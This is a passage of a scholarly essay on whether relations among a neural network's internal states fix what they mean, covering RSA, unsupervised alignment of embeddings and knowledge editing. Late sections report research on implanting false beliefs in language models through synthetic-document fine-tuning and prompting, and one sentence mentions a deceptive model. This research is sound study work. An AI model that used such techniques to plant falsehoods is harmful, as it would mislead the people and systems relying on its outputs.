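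Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions are too close together in the model's space, so other similarities obscure the analogy. But corresponding steps, such as doctor to patient and lawyer to client, were more alike in direction than chance would predict for all ten pairs, with average similarities between 0.25 and 0.55. The model seems to encode something these steps have in common. RSA mostly failed to detect it, so a poor RSA score isn't good evidence that a relation is absent.

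The result also depends on what is compared. Comparing the concepts' vectors instead of the moves between them still showed a match in Gemma for temperature and for importance and size, but not for the other two metaphors.

Cowley and colleagues think models arrange their states for related domains in similar ways so that a simple map is enough to compare the domains when needed. They cite a study by Gurnee and colleagues in which a model's attention heads aligned two curved sets of states before comparing them. But Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments don't show that Gemma uses the match between water words and temperatures for anything.

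### The same geometry from different properties

Fodor and Lepore's dog example relied on a coincidence between two people's spaces. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows that such coincidences can easily occur in real data. If the glossy things in a set of pictures tend to be round, a system that detects only gloss and one that detects only shape can have nearly the same table of distances.

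Dujmović and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses two systems that process points on a plane. In one, the similarity between two states depends on the distance between the points, while in the other it depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. If the inputs form two clusters, around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are far apart in both distance and angle, so the two systems have very similar geometries. If the clusters are around (1, 1) and (8, 8) instead, the distance between them is the same but the angle is zero, and the systems' geometries no longer match. They call the false match a mimic effect and its dependence on the choice of inputs a modulation effect.

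They then produced both effects in image classifiers. One network learned to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories. Others learned from copies of the photographs, each with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. These networks classified every image correctly when the pixel was present but performed close to chance without it, so they had learned to ignore the objects in the photographs.

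In one set of copies, the experimenters placed the pixels so that the distances between them followed the first network's distances between categories. If "cat" and "dog" were close together in that network, their pixels were close together in the image. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the first network and these copies was about as high as between two normal networks. The score was much lower for copies with other pixel placements, and on images without the pixel it was low for all the copies.

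The same method worked with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain region involved in recognising objects. Dujmović and colleagues arranged small white patches to follow the distances between categories in the recordings. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did.

Real photographs aren't arranged to match brain scans, so in a final experiment Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels without using any brain data. They followed the natural grouping of the categories, putting the pixels for living things near each other and, within those, the pixels for faces near each other. With this placement, the match to human brain activity was as good as a normally trained network's, while random placement gave a significantly lower score. Many properties of real images, such as colour and texture,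 probably follow the same grouping, since cats and dogs look more alike than cats and ships. That makes false matches plausible in existing studies, but Dujmović and colleagues don't claim to have found one.

The match between the patch network and the monkey disappears when the patches are removed. Someone who thinks that meaning consists only of similarities among states could therefore say that the two represent the categories alike only for images with patches. A defender of conceptual roles could reply that a state's role includes what it would do in other circumstances, where the two systems differ. That is a good reply, but it means that a match on one set of inputs cannot establish a shared role. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on more varied inputs and running controlled experiments that separate the properties that might explain a match.

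### Distance measures and better statistics

RSA scores also depend on how one measures distance. In the first toy network, "queen" and "king" are further apart than "table" and "tables" by straight-line distance (4 against 2.83) but closer by cosine distance (1.33 against 2), because only straight-line distance depends on the vectors' lengths. Dujmović and colleagues cite a study by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues that compared many such measures on brain data. The choice of measure significantly changed the results, and no measure was best in every study. Subtracting the average activation beforehand, a common step, can also change which items count as most alike. An experimenter who tries several measures and reports only the best can therefore get a high score by luck.

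A large table of distances can also make a sample look bigger than it is. Cowley and colleagues' 49 moves give 1,176 pairs, but all of them come from 18 words. One unusual word affects every move it belongs to, so the entries are not independent. The shuffles account for this in testing whether the pairing is better than chance for these words, but they don't show that the result would hold for other words.

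Schütt and colleagues, in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, offer better tools for generalising in this way, designed mainly for brain data. Researchers usually want their conclusions to hold for new people and new stimuli. They can estimate how much a score would vary by repeatedly drawing random samples from the people and stimuli they have, with some appearing more than once. Doing this for both at the same time counts the measurement noise three times, whereas resampling either one alone counts it once. Apart from some small correction factors, the right estimate is therefore

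variance = 2 × (people alone + stimuli alone) − both together

The uncorrected estimate is too large, so researchers who use it may miss real differences between models. Schütt and colleagues also fit models with adjustable parameters on some of the people and stimuli and test them on the rest. This requires at least six stimuli, because a test on fewer than three would leave too few distances to compare. In simulations where the correct model was known, the conclusions held for new people and stimuli as they should.

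Noise also makes distances look larger than they are, because random errors push two measurements apart even when the true states are identical. Some newer distance measures avoid this by combining differences from independent repeated measurements. The errors then cancel on average, so identical states get an average distance of zero.

These methods reduce the risk of false conclusions from small or noisy samples, but they can't detect a mimic effect. If the misleading patch is in every image, it will also be in the test images. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) accept that a claim about representation must also pass a test of use like Harding's, in which researchers change the activity and look for effects on behaviour. In the toy example, setting h3 to 0 in the first two networks leaves every verb unchanged and raises their RSA score from 0.5 to 1.

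## Whether relations alone can identify a concept

RSA needs a list of which item in one system goes with which item in the other. If relations fix meaning, we should be able to recover that list from the distances between items within each system. Trying to do this is called unsupervised alignment.

### Matching by distances alone

Suppose two systems have states for the same n items, and we know the distances within each system but not which state goes with which. A matching π pairs each item i in the first system with an item π(i) in the second. Its distortion is

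Σ (D(i, j) − D′(π(i), π(j)))²

where D and D′ are the two tables of distances and the sum covers every pair of items. The best matching is the one with the least distortion. It can be hard to find, because n items allow n! matchings, which is already 3,628,800 for ten items.

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is a more flexible version of the same idea. It lets an item be shared among several partners, with Γ(i, k) as the share of item i that goes to item k, and minimises

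Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l)

over all i, j, k and l. A computer can improve Γ in small steps, which is much faster than trying every matching. But the steps may end at a matching that no small change improves and that is still wrong.

In the toy network, a perfect fit is not enough to identify each noun. If we shuffle its six nouns and match them to an unshuffled copy, 4 of the 720 matchings have no distortion. One is correct. Another exchanges every singular with its plural, a third exchanges "queen" with "king" and "queens" with "kings", and the last does both. We can tell from the distances that a state belongs to either "table" or "tables", but not which. Someone who picked one of the four matchings at random would label a third of the nouns correctly on average.

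In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) argued that larger conceptual systems have less of this ambiguity. They started from W. V. O. Quine's puzzle, in which a speaker points at a rabbit and says "gavagai", which might mean the animal, its ears or its fur. Quine suggested that a word's meaning may come from its place in a system of concepts. Roads and Love proposed that each concept has a distinctive pattern of similarities to the others, and that this pattern recurs in text, images and sound because all three reflect the same world.

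To test this, they made matchings between text and image concepts with known numbers of errors, and checked whether more accurate matchings fitted better. The correlation between fit and accuracy was only 0.16 with 10 concepts, but rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. With two concepts, fit can't distinguish the correct matching from the swapped one, because there is only one distance to compare.

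This shows that fit is a good guide to accuracy in large systems, but not that anyone could find the right matching, since Roads and Love used the labels to construct theirs. Some wrong matchings also fitted better than the correct one. Most of their image vectors came from human annotations of which objects appear together, so people had already divided the pictures into concepts. Fit also fell much more for large mistakes than for small ones. Confusing two concepts from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered it by 0.16% on average, while confusing two from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered it by 1.31%.

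### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) searched for a matching without using labels in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*. They used similarity ratings of pairs from 93 colours, given by 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings, giving each colour as a six-character HEX code, the format used in web pages. They ran the search 500 times, kept the matching with the least distortion, and only then checked it against the labels.

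| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation of ratings or distances | Colours matched correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4 |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8 |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5 |

Random matching would pair about 1.1% of the colours correctly. LAB is a standard colour space whose distances are meant to approximate the differences people see. Its correlation is nearly as high as GPT-4's, but the search matched hardly any of its colours correctly. This is possible because the correlation measures how well the correct pairing fits, while the search also depends on whether another pairing fits better. The percentage of exact matches can understate a resemblance because it counts a match to a similar colour as an error. GPT-3.5's wrong matches were mostly to similar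 colours, unlike LAB's.

The GPT data are ratings, not activations. GPT-4 was probably trained on a great deal of text about colour, and it could have computed each rating from the two codes even if its internal states for the colours were arranged quite differently. The poor matches for RGB and LAB make it unlikely that GPT-4 simply applied one of those formulas, but they don't show how it produced the ratings. A direct test would record an activation for each colour and match the distances between those activations.

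### Matching the insides of networks

Later experiments did use networks' internal numbers, though for other concepts. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then hid which of the ten output neurons stood for which digit. The only evidence left was how similar the neurons' incoming weights were to one another. Lässig averaged these similarities over five labelled networks and tried all 3,628,800 ways of matching a new network's output neurons to those in the average.

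The best fit identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. It identified 38% correctly in networks with ordinary training, although both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. A network can therefore do its task even if its internal relations aren't enough to identify each neuron. When Lässig used only two neurons at a time, the matches were no better than chance, as Roads and Love's argument predicts.

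Text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector, have given the best results on a larger scale. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator called vec2vec on vectors that two such models had produced from different sets of passages. They trained it to produce vectors that another network couldn't distinguish from real ones, to recover the original vector after translating it there and back, and to preserve similarities between passages. On new passages, the right vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the models.

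In 6 of the 20 combinations, the untranslated vectors did about as well as the translated ones, so those models already had nearly compatible coordinates. When Jha and colleagues switched to medical records, accuracy fell as low as 1% for one combination. They also reported the best of several training runs, because training was unstable.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced this training with a simpler procedure. It groups each model's vectors into clusters, matches the clusters by the similarities between their centres, and uses the matched centres as landmarks. It then roughly matches passages across models by their similarity to every landmark, fits a nearly rigid rotation to these matches, and refines it. Dar got results as good as vec2vec's or better with 60,000 vectors instead of 2 million. The success of a rotation suggests that these text models arrange passages in much the same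 way.

### Images and text without pairs

Two text models may agree because they learned from similar text. Matching a language model to a vision model trained only on images is a harder test. For each of ten classes, such as cats and airplanes, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures and a language model's vectors for several descriptions. With the best vision model, matching the classes by distances alone was up to 80% correct on one set of pictures and 100% correct on another, compared with 10% by chance.

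They also tried larger problems, but only with sets of classes whose distances were already known to agree. Selecting those sets requires knowing the correct pairing, so the results show that some larger sets can be matched, but not that a typical one can. A failed match doesn't show that the relations are insufficient, because the search may have missed the best matching. On one ten-class problem, a common method found matchings with a distortion of 0.55 and an accuracy of 38%, while the matching with the lowest possible distortion, 0.32, was 100% accurate.

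Some of the agreement may not depend on learning. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers found that the two sets of distances agreed less as more of the correct pairs were shuffled, even with untrained networks. This may be because cats look more like dogs than like airplanes, and descriptions of cats share more words with descriptions of dogs. Comparing the results with those from untrained networks is therefore as important here as it is for probes.

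*Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) moves from class averages to individual images and captions. Its method, GeoWarP, starts from matched clusters, as Dar's does, then alternates between pairing each image with a caption under the current rotation and finding the rotation that best fits those pairs. The training data contained no image together with its own caption.

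The error rank is the fraction of candidates that end up closer than the true partner, so it is 0 for a perfect alignment and 0.5 for chance. GeoWarP averaged 0.154 across 21 combinations of vision and language models. Taking the images and captions from different datasets raised this only to 0.236, so the method wasn't just recovering a hidden pairing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, reached 0.0006. With 1,000 candidates, an average of 154 would be closer than the true partner for GeoWarP, and fewer than one for CLIP.

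An error rank of 0.154 is good evidence that the two kinds of model share a coarse arrangement, such as placing street scenes far from food, but matching at that level is far from identifying each item by its relations. GeoWarP worked best where the two spaces had similar geometry, but measuring that similarity requires known pairs. Nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data whether a match will succeed.

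### The dispute over a shared geometry

These methods rely on what Minyoung Huh and colleagues called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, whether they learn from images, text or something else. For their main evidence, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten images nearest to the image in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to the caption in a language model, then counted how many of these images and captions belonged to the same pairs. The overlap tended to be higher for better language models.

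Five papers in 2026 disagreed about what this shows. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. Measures that use all the distances or correlations at once give unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the images' partners, recomputed the best score each time, and set a threshold c that shuffled data rarely exceed. The corrected score is

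(score − c) / (1 − c)

or 0 if the score is below c. After this correction, the trend towards global agreement largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours survived, but agreement about how far apart the neighbours are did not.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubted that even the neighbourhoods in vision and language models agree in detail. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. In a set of millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. The overlap of the ten nearest neighbours between the two kinds of model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, though it stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew with the set. Two language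 models, or two vision models, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 even in the large sets, so adding items doesn't inevitably cause the drop.

Their results on longer captions matter because short captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Richer captions raised the agreement between vision and language models, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models. The vision and language models seem to differ in how they arrange the details, as well as in what information they have.

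*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied to Gröger and colleagues that agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods. The paper compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. Better models agreed more on which links belong in the tree, but this trend flattened as the comparison required closer agreement on the links' lengths.

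But every such tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the tree is mostly another measure of neighbours. The paper also argues that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a global trend. In one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, whereas comparing fixed layers preserved its direction. The paper concludes that global convergence is still an open question, and that the studies disagree partly because they test for agreement of different strengths.

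*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the link between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models depends on the captions. Koepke and colleagues had reported that recent language models no longer follow the original trend. Across the 21 language models Herbst and colleagues tested, the correlation between general-knowledge scores and agreement with a vision model was 0.66 when people had written detailed captions. It was still 0.59 when those captions were cut to a tenth of their length, but 0.46 with noisier Wikipedia captions. Even with good captions, the overlap between vision and language models was only a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind.

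For conceptual roles, how much detail models share matters more than whether they are converging. All these studies used pairs that were already known, and many matches can be wrong even when neighbour overlap is 0.3. The evidence so far suggests that relations can often identify the kind of thing an image model's state represents, but rarely the particular thing.

### When two answers fit equally well

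More data and better searches can't resolve an exact symmetry, such as the one in the toy network. In logic, for example, an operation f on two states, a and b, could give a when both inputs are a, and b otherwise. This operation is AND if a means true and b means false, but OR if the meanings are swapped.

| Inputs | Result | If a is TRUE and b is FALSE | If a is FALSE and b is TRUE |
|---|---|---|---|
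| a, a | a | TRUE, TRUE gives TRUE | FALSE, FALSE gives FALSE |
| a, b | b | TRUE, FALSE gives FALSE | FALSE, TRUE gives TRUE |
| b, a | b | FALSE, TRUE gives FALSE | TRUE, FALSE gives TRUE |
| b, b | b | FALSE, FALSE gives FALSE | TRUE, TRUE gives TRUE |

The function f is AND on the first reading and OR on the second. Circuits have the same ambiguity: a gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes AND if high means 1 and OR if high means 0.

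Adding more logical operations doesn't settle which state is TRUE. An operation that turns a into b and b into a is NOT on both readings. A second operation, g, gives b when both inputs are b and a otherwise. But g is OR if f is AND, and AND if f is OR, so exchanging a with b and f with g leaves the whole pattern unchanged. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that AND gets its meaning from how it interacts with TRUE and FALSE, but this works only if something else establishes which state is TRUE.

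Colours raise the same problem. If 12 hues were evenly spaced around a circle, we could rotate the circle by any number of steps, or flip it over, without changing the distances between hues. That gives 24 perfect matchings, and most of them pair the state for red with some other colour. People's ratings of the 93 colours that Kawakita and colleagues tested must be less regular than this. Otherwise, the rotated matchings would have fitted GPT-4's ratings as well as the correct one did, and the search could not have identified the correct one.

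### Newman's objection

A pattern may also fit things that have nothing to do with the concept. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know the physical world only through its structure. Newman replied that any collection of things has any structure, provided that there are enough of them. For example, we could pair six mugs with the toy network's six nouns and define the "distance" between two mugs as the distance between the states for their nouns. The mugs would then have the same structure as the states. If knowing a collection's structure means knowing only that *some* relation arranges it in a certain pattern, we know little more than how many things it contains.

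The usual reply is that only some relations count, such as causal relations or real physical distances. This rules out the example of the mugs and protects the matching experiments from the simplest form of the objection. Kawakita and colleagues collected both sets of colour ratings before comparing them, rather than inventing a relation to make GPT-4's colours fit. There are 4,278 distances between 93 colours, so a close match is very unlikely to be an accident. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that researchers who allow any invertible alignment map have no such protection.

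For a neural network, the relation should presumably be one that the network uses. Straight-line distance may not qualify, because in the toy network it depends heavily on gender, which plays no part in choosing the verb. Even relations that a system uses may not identify a single subject matter, because sounds ordered from quiet to loud can have the same spacing as temperatures ordered from cold to hot.

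Matching also has this last problem, because its labels come from outside the relations being compared. Lässig's reference networks had labelled outputs, and Kawakita and colleagues knew which colours people had seen. Matching transferred those labels to a second system. A match is evidence that two states have corresponding places in their systems. We can infer that they have the same content only if we already know the content of one and no other content would fit that place.

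### How much anchoring is enough

An anchor is a state whose identity we know independently, for example from the input that causes it or the action it leads to. Very few anchors are often enough to resolve an exact symmetry. If a system uses *a* to mark the sentences it accepts and acts on, then *a* is TRUE and *f* is AND. In the toy network, identifying "queen" settles both number and gender, while identifying "table" settles only number. For the 12 evenly spaced hues, knowing one colour leaves two possible matchings, and knowing a second leaves only one, unless it is directly opposite the first.

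Real systems need more, because their geometries only roughly agree. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues gave GeoWarP between 0 and 1,000 known image-caption pairs for one combination of models. With up to 20 pairs, its error rank was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best rival method, and with 100 pairs it was 3.2 times lower. The rivals that matched GeoWarP's zero-pair result needed 100 to 500 pairs to do so. In that experiment, the shared geometry substituted for a few hundred known pairs, but adding a few pairs still improved the match considerably.

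Anchors, or pairs already known to match, can't remove differences in how two systems arrange things. If a vision model groups cars by pose and a language model groups them by make, knowing the correct matches for 20 cars won't let a rotation match all the others. A more flexible map might, but it would supply some of the structure itself, so the experiment would no longer test whether the original relations identify each concept.

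What counts as an anchor depends on the version of conceptual-role theory. Someone who allows only relations among internal states can't use any anchors, so they have to accept that a and b might be interchangeable. Block and Harman can use them, because their roles include inputs and outputs. But a language model trained only on text has only tokens as anchors. A token can anchor a state to the word "red", but Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imaginary language English* would provide the same anchors, although its words mean something else. A camera would give the model a different kind of anchor, because red things would then help cause its states.

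## Testing inferential role by intervening on states

To test a claim about inference, an experimenter has to change one of the model's states and see which of its conclusions change. Even a perfect match between two systems' distances doesn't show that they draw the same conclusions.

### Mixing two family trees

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, ran experiments of this kind on 11 open-weight models with 600 million to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a short story, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol," and asked about something the story implied but didn't state, such as who Carol's grandmother was. The stories covered 14 settings, drawn from family trees, orderings such as age and height, networks of genes or neurons that activate or suppress one another, and equivalence. Models above about 10 billion parameters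 answered reliably in most settings, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

A model could store "Alice has daughter Beth" in at least two ways. It could tag Beth with the fact "has mother Alice", or it could form an outline of the family with a place for each person, then bind the names to the places. Both methods give the same answers to questions about ordinary stories, so Qin and colleagues distinguish them by mixing the states from two stories. In what they call a mosaic experiment, they record the model's states at every layer for every token of each story, combine parts of both into a new set, and make the model answer questions from it. This is an interchange intervention on whole tokens that doesn't require training an alignment map.

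The control story was about Alice, Beth and Carol, and the donor story was "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." Qin and colleagues replaced the states at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". Information in a transformer only flows forwards, so the model hasn't read all of "Daisy has daughter Eve" until it reaches "Eve". If it stores the relationship as a tag, the tag "has mother Daisy" has to be in Eve's states and should move with them. If Eve's states hold only her name and her place in the family, the replacement should put Eve in Beth's place, with Alice as her mother.

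The models answered that Eve's mother was Alice. In the family-tree experiment on Gemma-3-27B, "Daisy" gained almost no probability. The model also answered that Eve's daughter was Carol, and that Carol was still Alice's granddaughter. These answers are informative because the second sentence still began with Beth's own states. If the model had stored two separate mother–daughter pairs connected only by the name "Beth", Eve would have had no daughter. The two mentions of Beth must therefore share a marker for one place in the family, and Eve had acquired that marker. When asked who Alice's daughter was, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names belonged to that place.

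The marker doesn't seem to be a position in the text. Qin and colleagues swapped the positions of Alice's and Beth's states, and the answers hardly changed. The states themselves might also record position, so the researchers varied the number of spaces before the story and took each name's state from a version in which that name occupied the other name's position in the control. That made little difference either. But neither test changed the order in which the story introduced people. The marker could therefore mean only "second person mentioned", with the family relations stored in the links between markers.

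### Moving people and combining links

If names and places are separate, they may simply add up:

state(name, place) ≈ vector for the name + vector for the place

Subtracting Daisy's state as the first person in one story from her state as the third person in another should then cancel her name and leave only the difference between the two places. Qin and colleagues call this difference a role-swap vector. They added it to Alice's state and subtracted it from Carol's in a story that didn't mention Daisy. The model answered as if Alice and Carol had changed places, making Alice the granddaughter. The swap worked in most settings. The exceptions all involved orderings, perhaps because later tokens had kept copies of the original information.

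Qin and colleagues also tested when the models work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. They could do this while reading, or they could store the two links and combine them only when a question requires it. The donor story was now "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol," which makes Carol Alice's sister. The researchers copied the donor's states for the end of the second sentence, from "has daughter" to "Carol", into the control story. If those states recorded Carol's relation to Alice, the models should have treated her as Alice's sister. They mostly still treated her as the granddaughter, so they seem to store links between pairs of people and combine them on demand.

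However, exchanging the control and donor stories gave a different result in Gemma-3-27B. The model then answered some questions about Alice and Carol according to the donor story, and another according to the control. The swap also disrupted the link between Beth and Carol, which was the same in both stories. Qin and colleagues suggest that the model also keeps some information about longer chains, but they don't know why it uses this information for only some questions.

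### False memories

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model has to get from Beth's name to her place, then to her mother's place, and then to her mother's name. It does this with attention. Each earlier token supplies keys, which determine whether a later token retrieves anything from it, and values, which are what the later token retrieves. Qin and colleagues replaced most keys and values with averages over many sets of names. The model still answered well when only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, still carried information about the particular names. These were sufficient but not necessary, because at some stages the ones that had been replaced also worked by themselves.

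Qin and colleagues then replaced the values that led from Alice's place to her name with Daisy's. The model now answered "Daisy" when asked who Beth's mother was, but still answered "Beth" when asked who Alice's daughter was, and these answers can't both be true. With yes-or-no questions, however, changing the keys for Alice's name affected both directions. Similar edits had predictable effects in many other settings, though not all.

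The one-way false memory shows that the model's answers about mothers and daughters normally agree because it draws both from the same stored states, and that it doesn't check one answer against the other. Ordinary questions could not have shown this. Block's theory can allow it, since the theory defines a role by what leads to what, regardless of how. But an experimenter who tested the inference in only one direction would have missed the inconsistency.

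These experiments are good evidence that large models reason with reusable structures, but weaker evidence about any particular concept. The same pattern appeared for daughters, bosses and genes, so it mostly shows how a model tracks which item holds which position in a relation. Whether a state has the role of *daughter* depends on the conclusions that follow from *daughter* but not from *employee*.

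### The consequences of an edited fact

Researchers who edit facts in language models have tested these more specific consequences. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, objected that most tests of an edit checked only whether the model repeated the new fact and left unrelated facts unchanged. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas, the model should also say that Prince is Nicholas's brother. It should combine the new fact with others, for example by including Nicholas's profession when asked for the professions of Prince's siblings, and give the same answer when the question uses Prince's full name. It should also still name Tyka as his sister and correctly identify his mother.

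Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test facts that the model had gotten right before the edit. When a question used a different name for the same person, edited models were at least 86.8% accurate. They did much worse on consequences. After edits with ROME, a method that rewrites weights in a model's MLP layers, GPT-2 got 26.5% of the logical consequences right and about 38% of the questions that combined the edited fact with another. It also kept only 37.6% of the facts about the same subject that should not have changed. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance generally falls further as the number of steps increases.

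Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. For the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA, average accuracy was 29 points higher than with ROME. These models are old, so we can infer little about current ones from their scores, but the results show why a correct direct answer is weak evidence of a changed belief. In a sample of ROME's failures on GPT-2, the model gave the old answer only 27% of the time. Otherwise it refused, gave another wrong answer or produced unrelated text, so the edit had often disturbed related knowledge without updating it.

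Deciding what should follow from an edit is hard. In Cohen and colleagues' example, Prince's mother should stay the same when he gains a brother. But under one of their general rules, siblings have the same mother, so Prince's mother would change to the new brother's mother. People would probably conclude that the two were half-brothers. Researchers testing for a kinship concept have to settle such cases in advance, or they may count a sensible answer as an error.

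### How deeply a model believes something

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested both whether implanted facts have consequences and whether they survive questioning. The researchers tried to implant false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They tried prompting the model persuasively, editing its weights directly, and fine-tuning it on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true.

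For the cake claim, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at high temperatures. Prompting and training on synthetic documents led the model to use false claims in tasks like these, while direct editing did poorly. They then told the model that it had learned something false, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents usually defended it unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the error in a text.

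After either method, an ordinary truth probe mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, so it didn't reveal the difference between the methods. A stricter probe, trained partly on other implanted facts, identified most of the implanted claims as false but missed the most plausible of those implanted with synthetic documents. Even where it succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claim. The synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on this difference.

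Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a prompt instill false beliefs as deeply as training on documents does. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by its claim inside a special tag. They then put new claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as the source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. But the new beliefs were weaker under challenge than those of models trained on documents about a single claim.

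They also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a middle-layer state makes more likely. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were much more prominent when the original model processed a false claim than when the trained one did. Under the lens, the trained model's states for a false claim in the tag looked much like those for a true one. So, at least by this measure, the internal evidence agrees with the behaviour.

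Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the tag. Its belief rate rose further on several tests, but they warn that training on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. Tests of inferential role have the same problem. If an experimenter fits an intervention to every conclusion on a list, success on that list shows little about what the state does.

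### Words with new meanings

Conceptual-role theory predicts that giving a word new relations should give it a new meaning. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for 870 ordered pairs of words drawn from a set of 30. A model told that "letter" means "mouse", for example, should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ___" with "letter". Across the pairs, the average probability of the redefined word in such sentences rose from 0% to 59%, while that of the usual word fell from 18% to 2%.

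A single later sentence could undo this. After the instruction that "letter" means "mouse", an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made the model prefer "mouse" again. The same kind of sentence had little effect without an instruction. After the instruction that "mouse" means "letter", the odd sentence "The letter eats crumbs" made the model behave as if "letter" meant "mouse" instead. The model's behavior therefore depended on both the stated meaning and how the text used the words.

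That fits the idea that use determines meaning, but the experiment tests only which word the model writes. The model could represent a mouse internally and substitute the word "letter" only at the final step, in which case no state for "letter" would have acquired the role of *mouse*. To test this, one could ask the model whether the "letter" has a tail or needs a stamp, then swap the state at "letter" between prompts with and without the redefinition. If the state has the new role, swapping it should change the answers.

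### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for a state that marks sentences as true or false. The better a state meets them, the more belief-like it is.

Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about things the model should know. This rules out a model whose "beliefs" couldn't explain its success. It doesn't rule out a state that tracks what most Westerners believe or what is easy to check online, because these properties coincide with truth on most datasets. Accuracy is also a poor guide to implanted beliefs, which are false by design, so Herrmann and Levinstein apply it only to questions where they expect the model to be right.

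Coherence requires the state to be consistent with logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and "the cup is not to the right of the dog" as false. This standard is the closest to inferential role. We can test it without knowing the right answers. For example, the state should mark the number of stars in the Milky Way as either odd or even, but not both. But coherence isn't enough either, because a state that tracks what is true in a novel can be just as coherent as one that tracks what is true in the world.

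Uniformity requires that the same method of reading truth from a model's internal states work for cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for the researcher's convenience. I don't think conceptual-role theory needs it, because a model could store beliefs about families and beliefs about numbers along different directions and still draw the right conclusions from both.

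The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the state as a belief. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If an experimenter changes the model's internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should recommend something else. This standard is difficult to test because we often don't know the model's goal. More accurate beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but would affect their answers differently.

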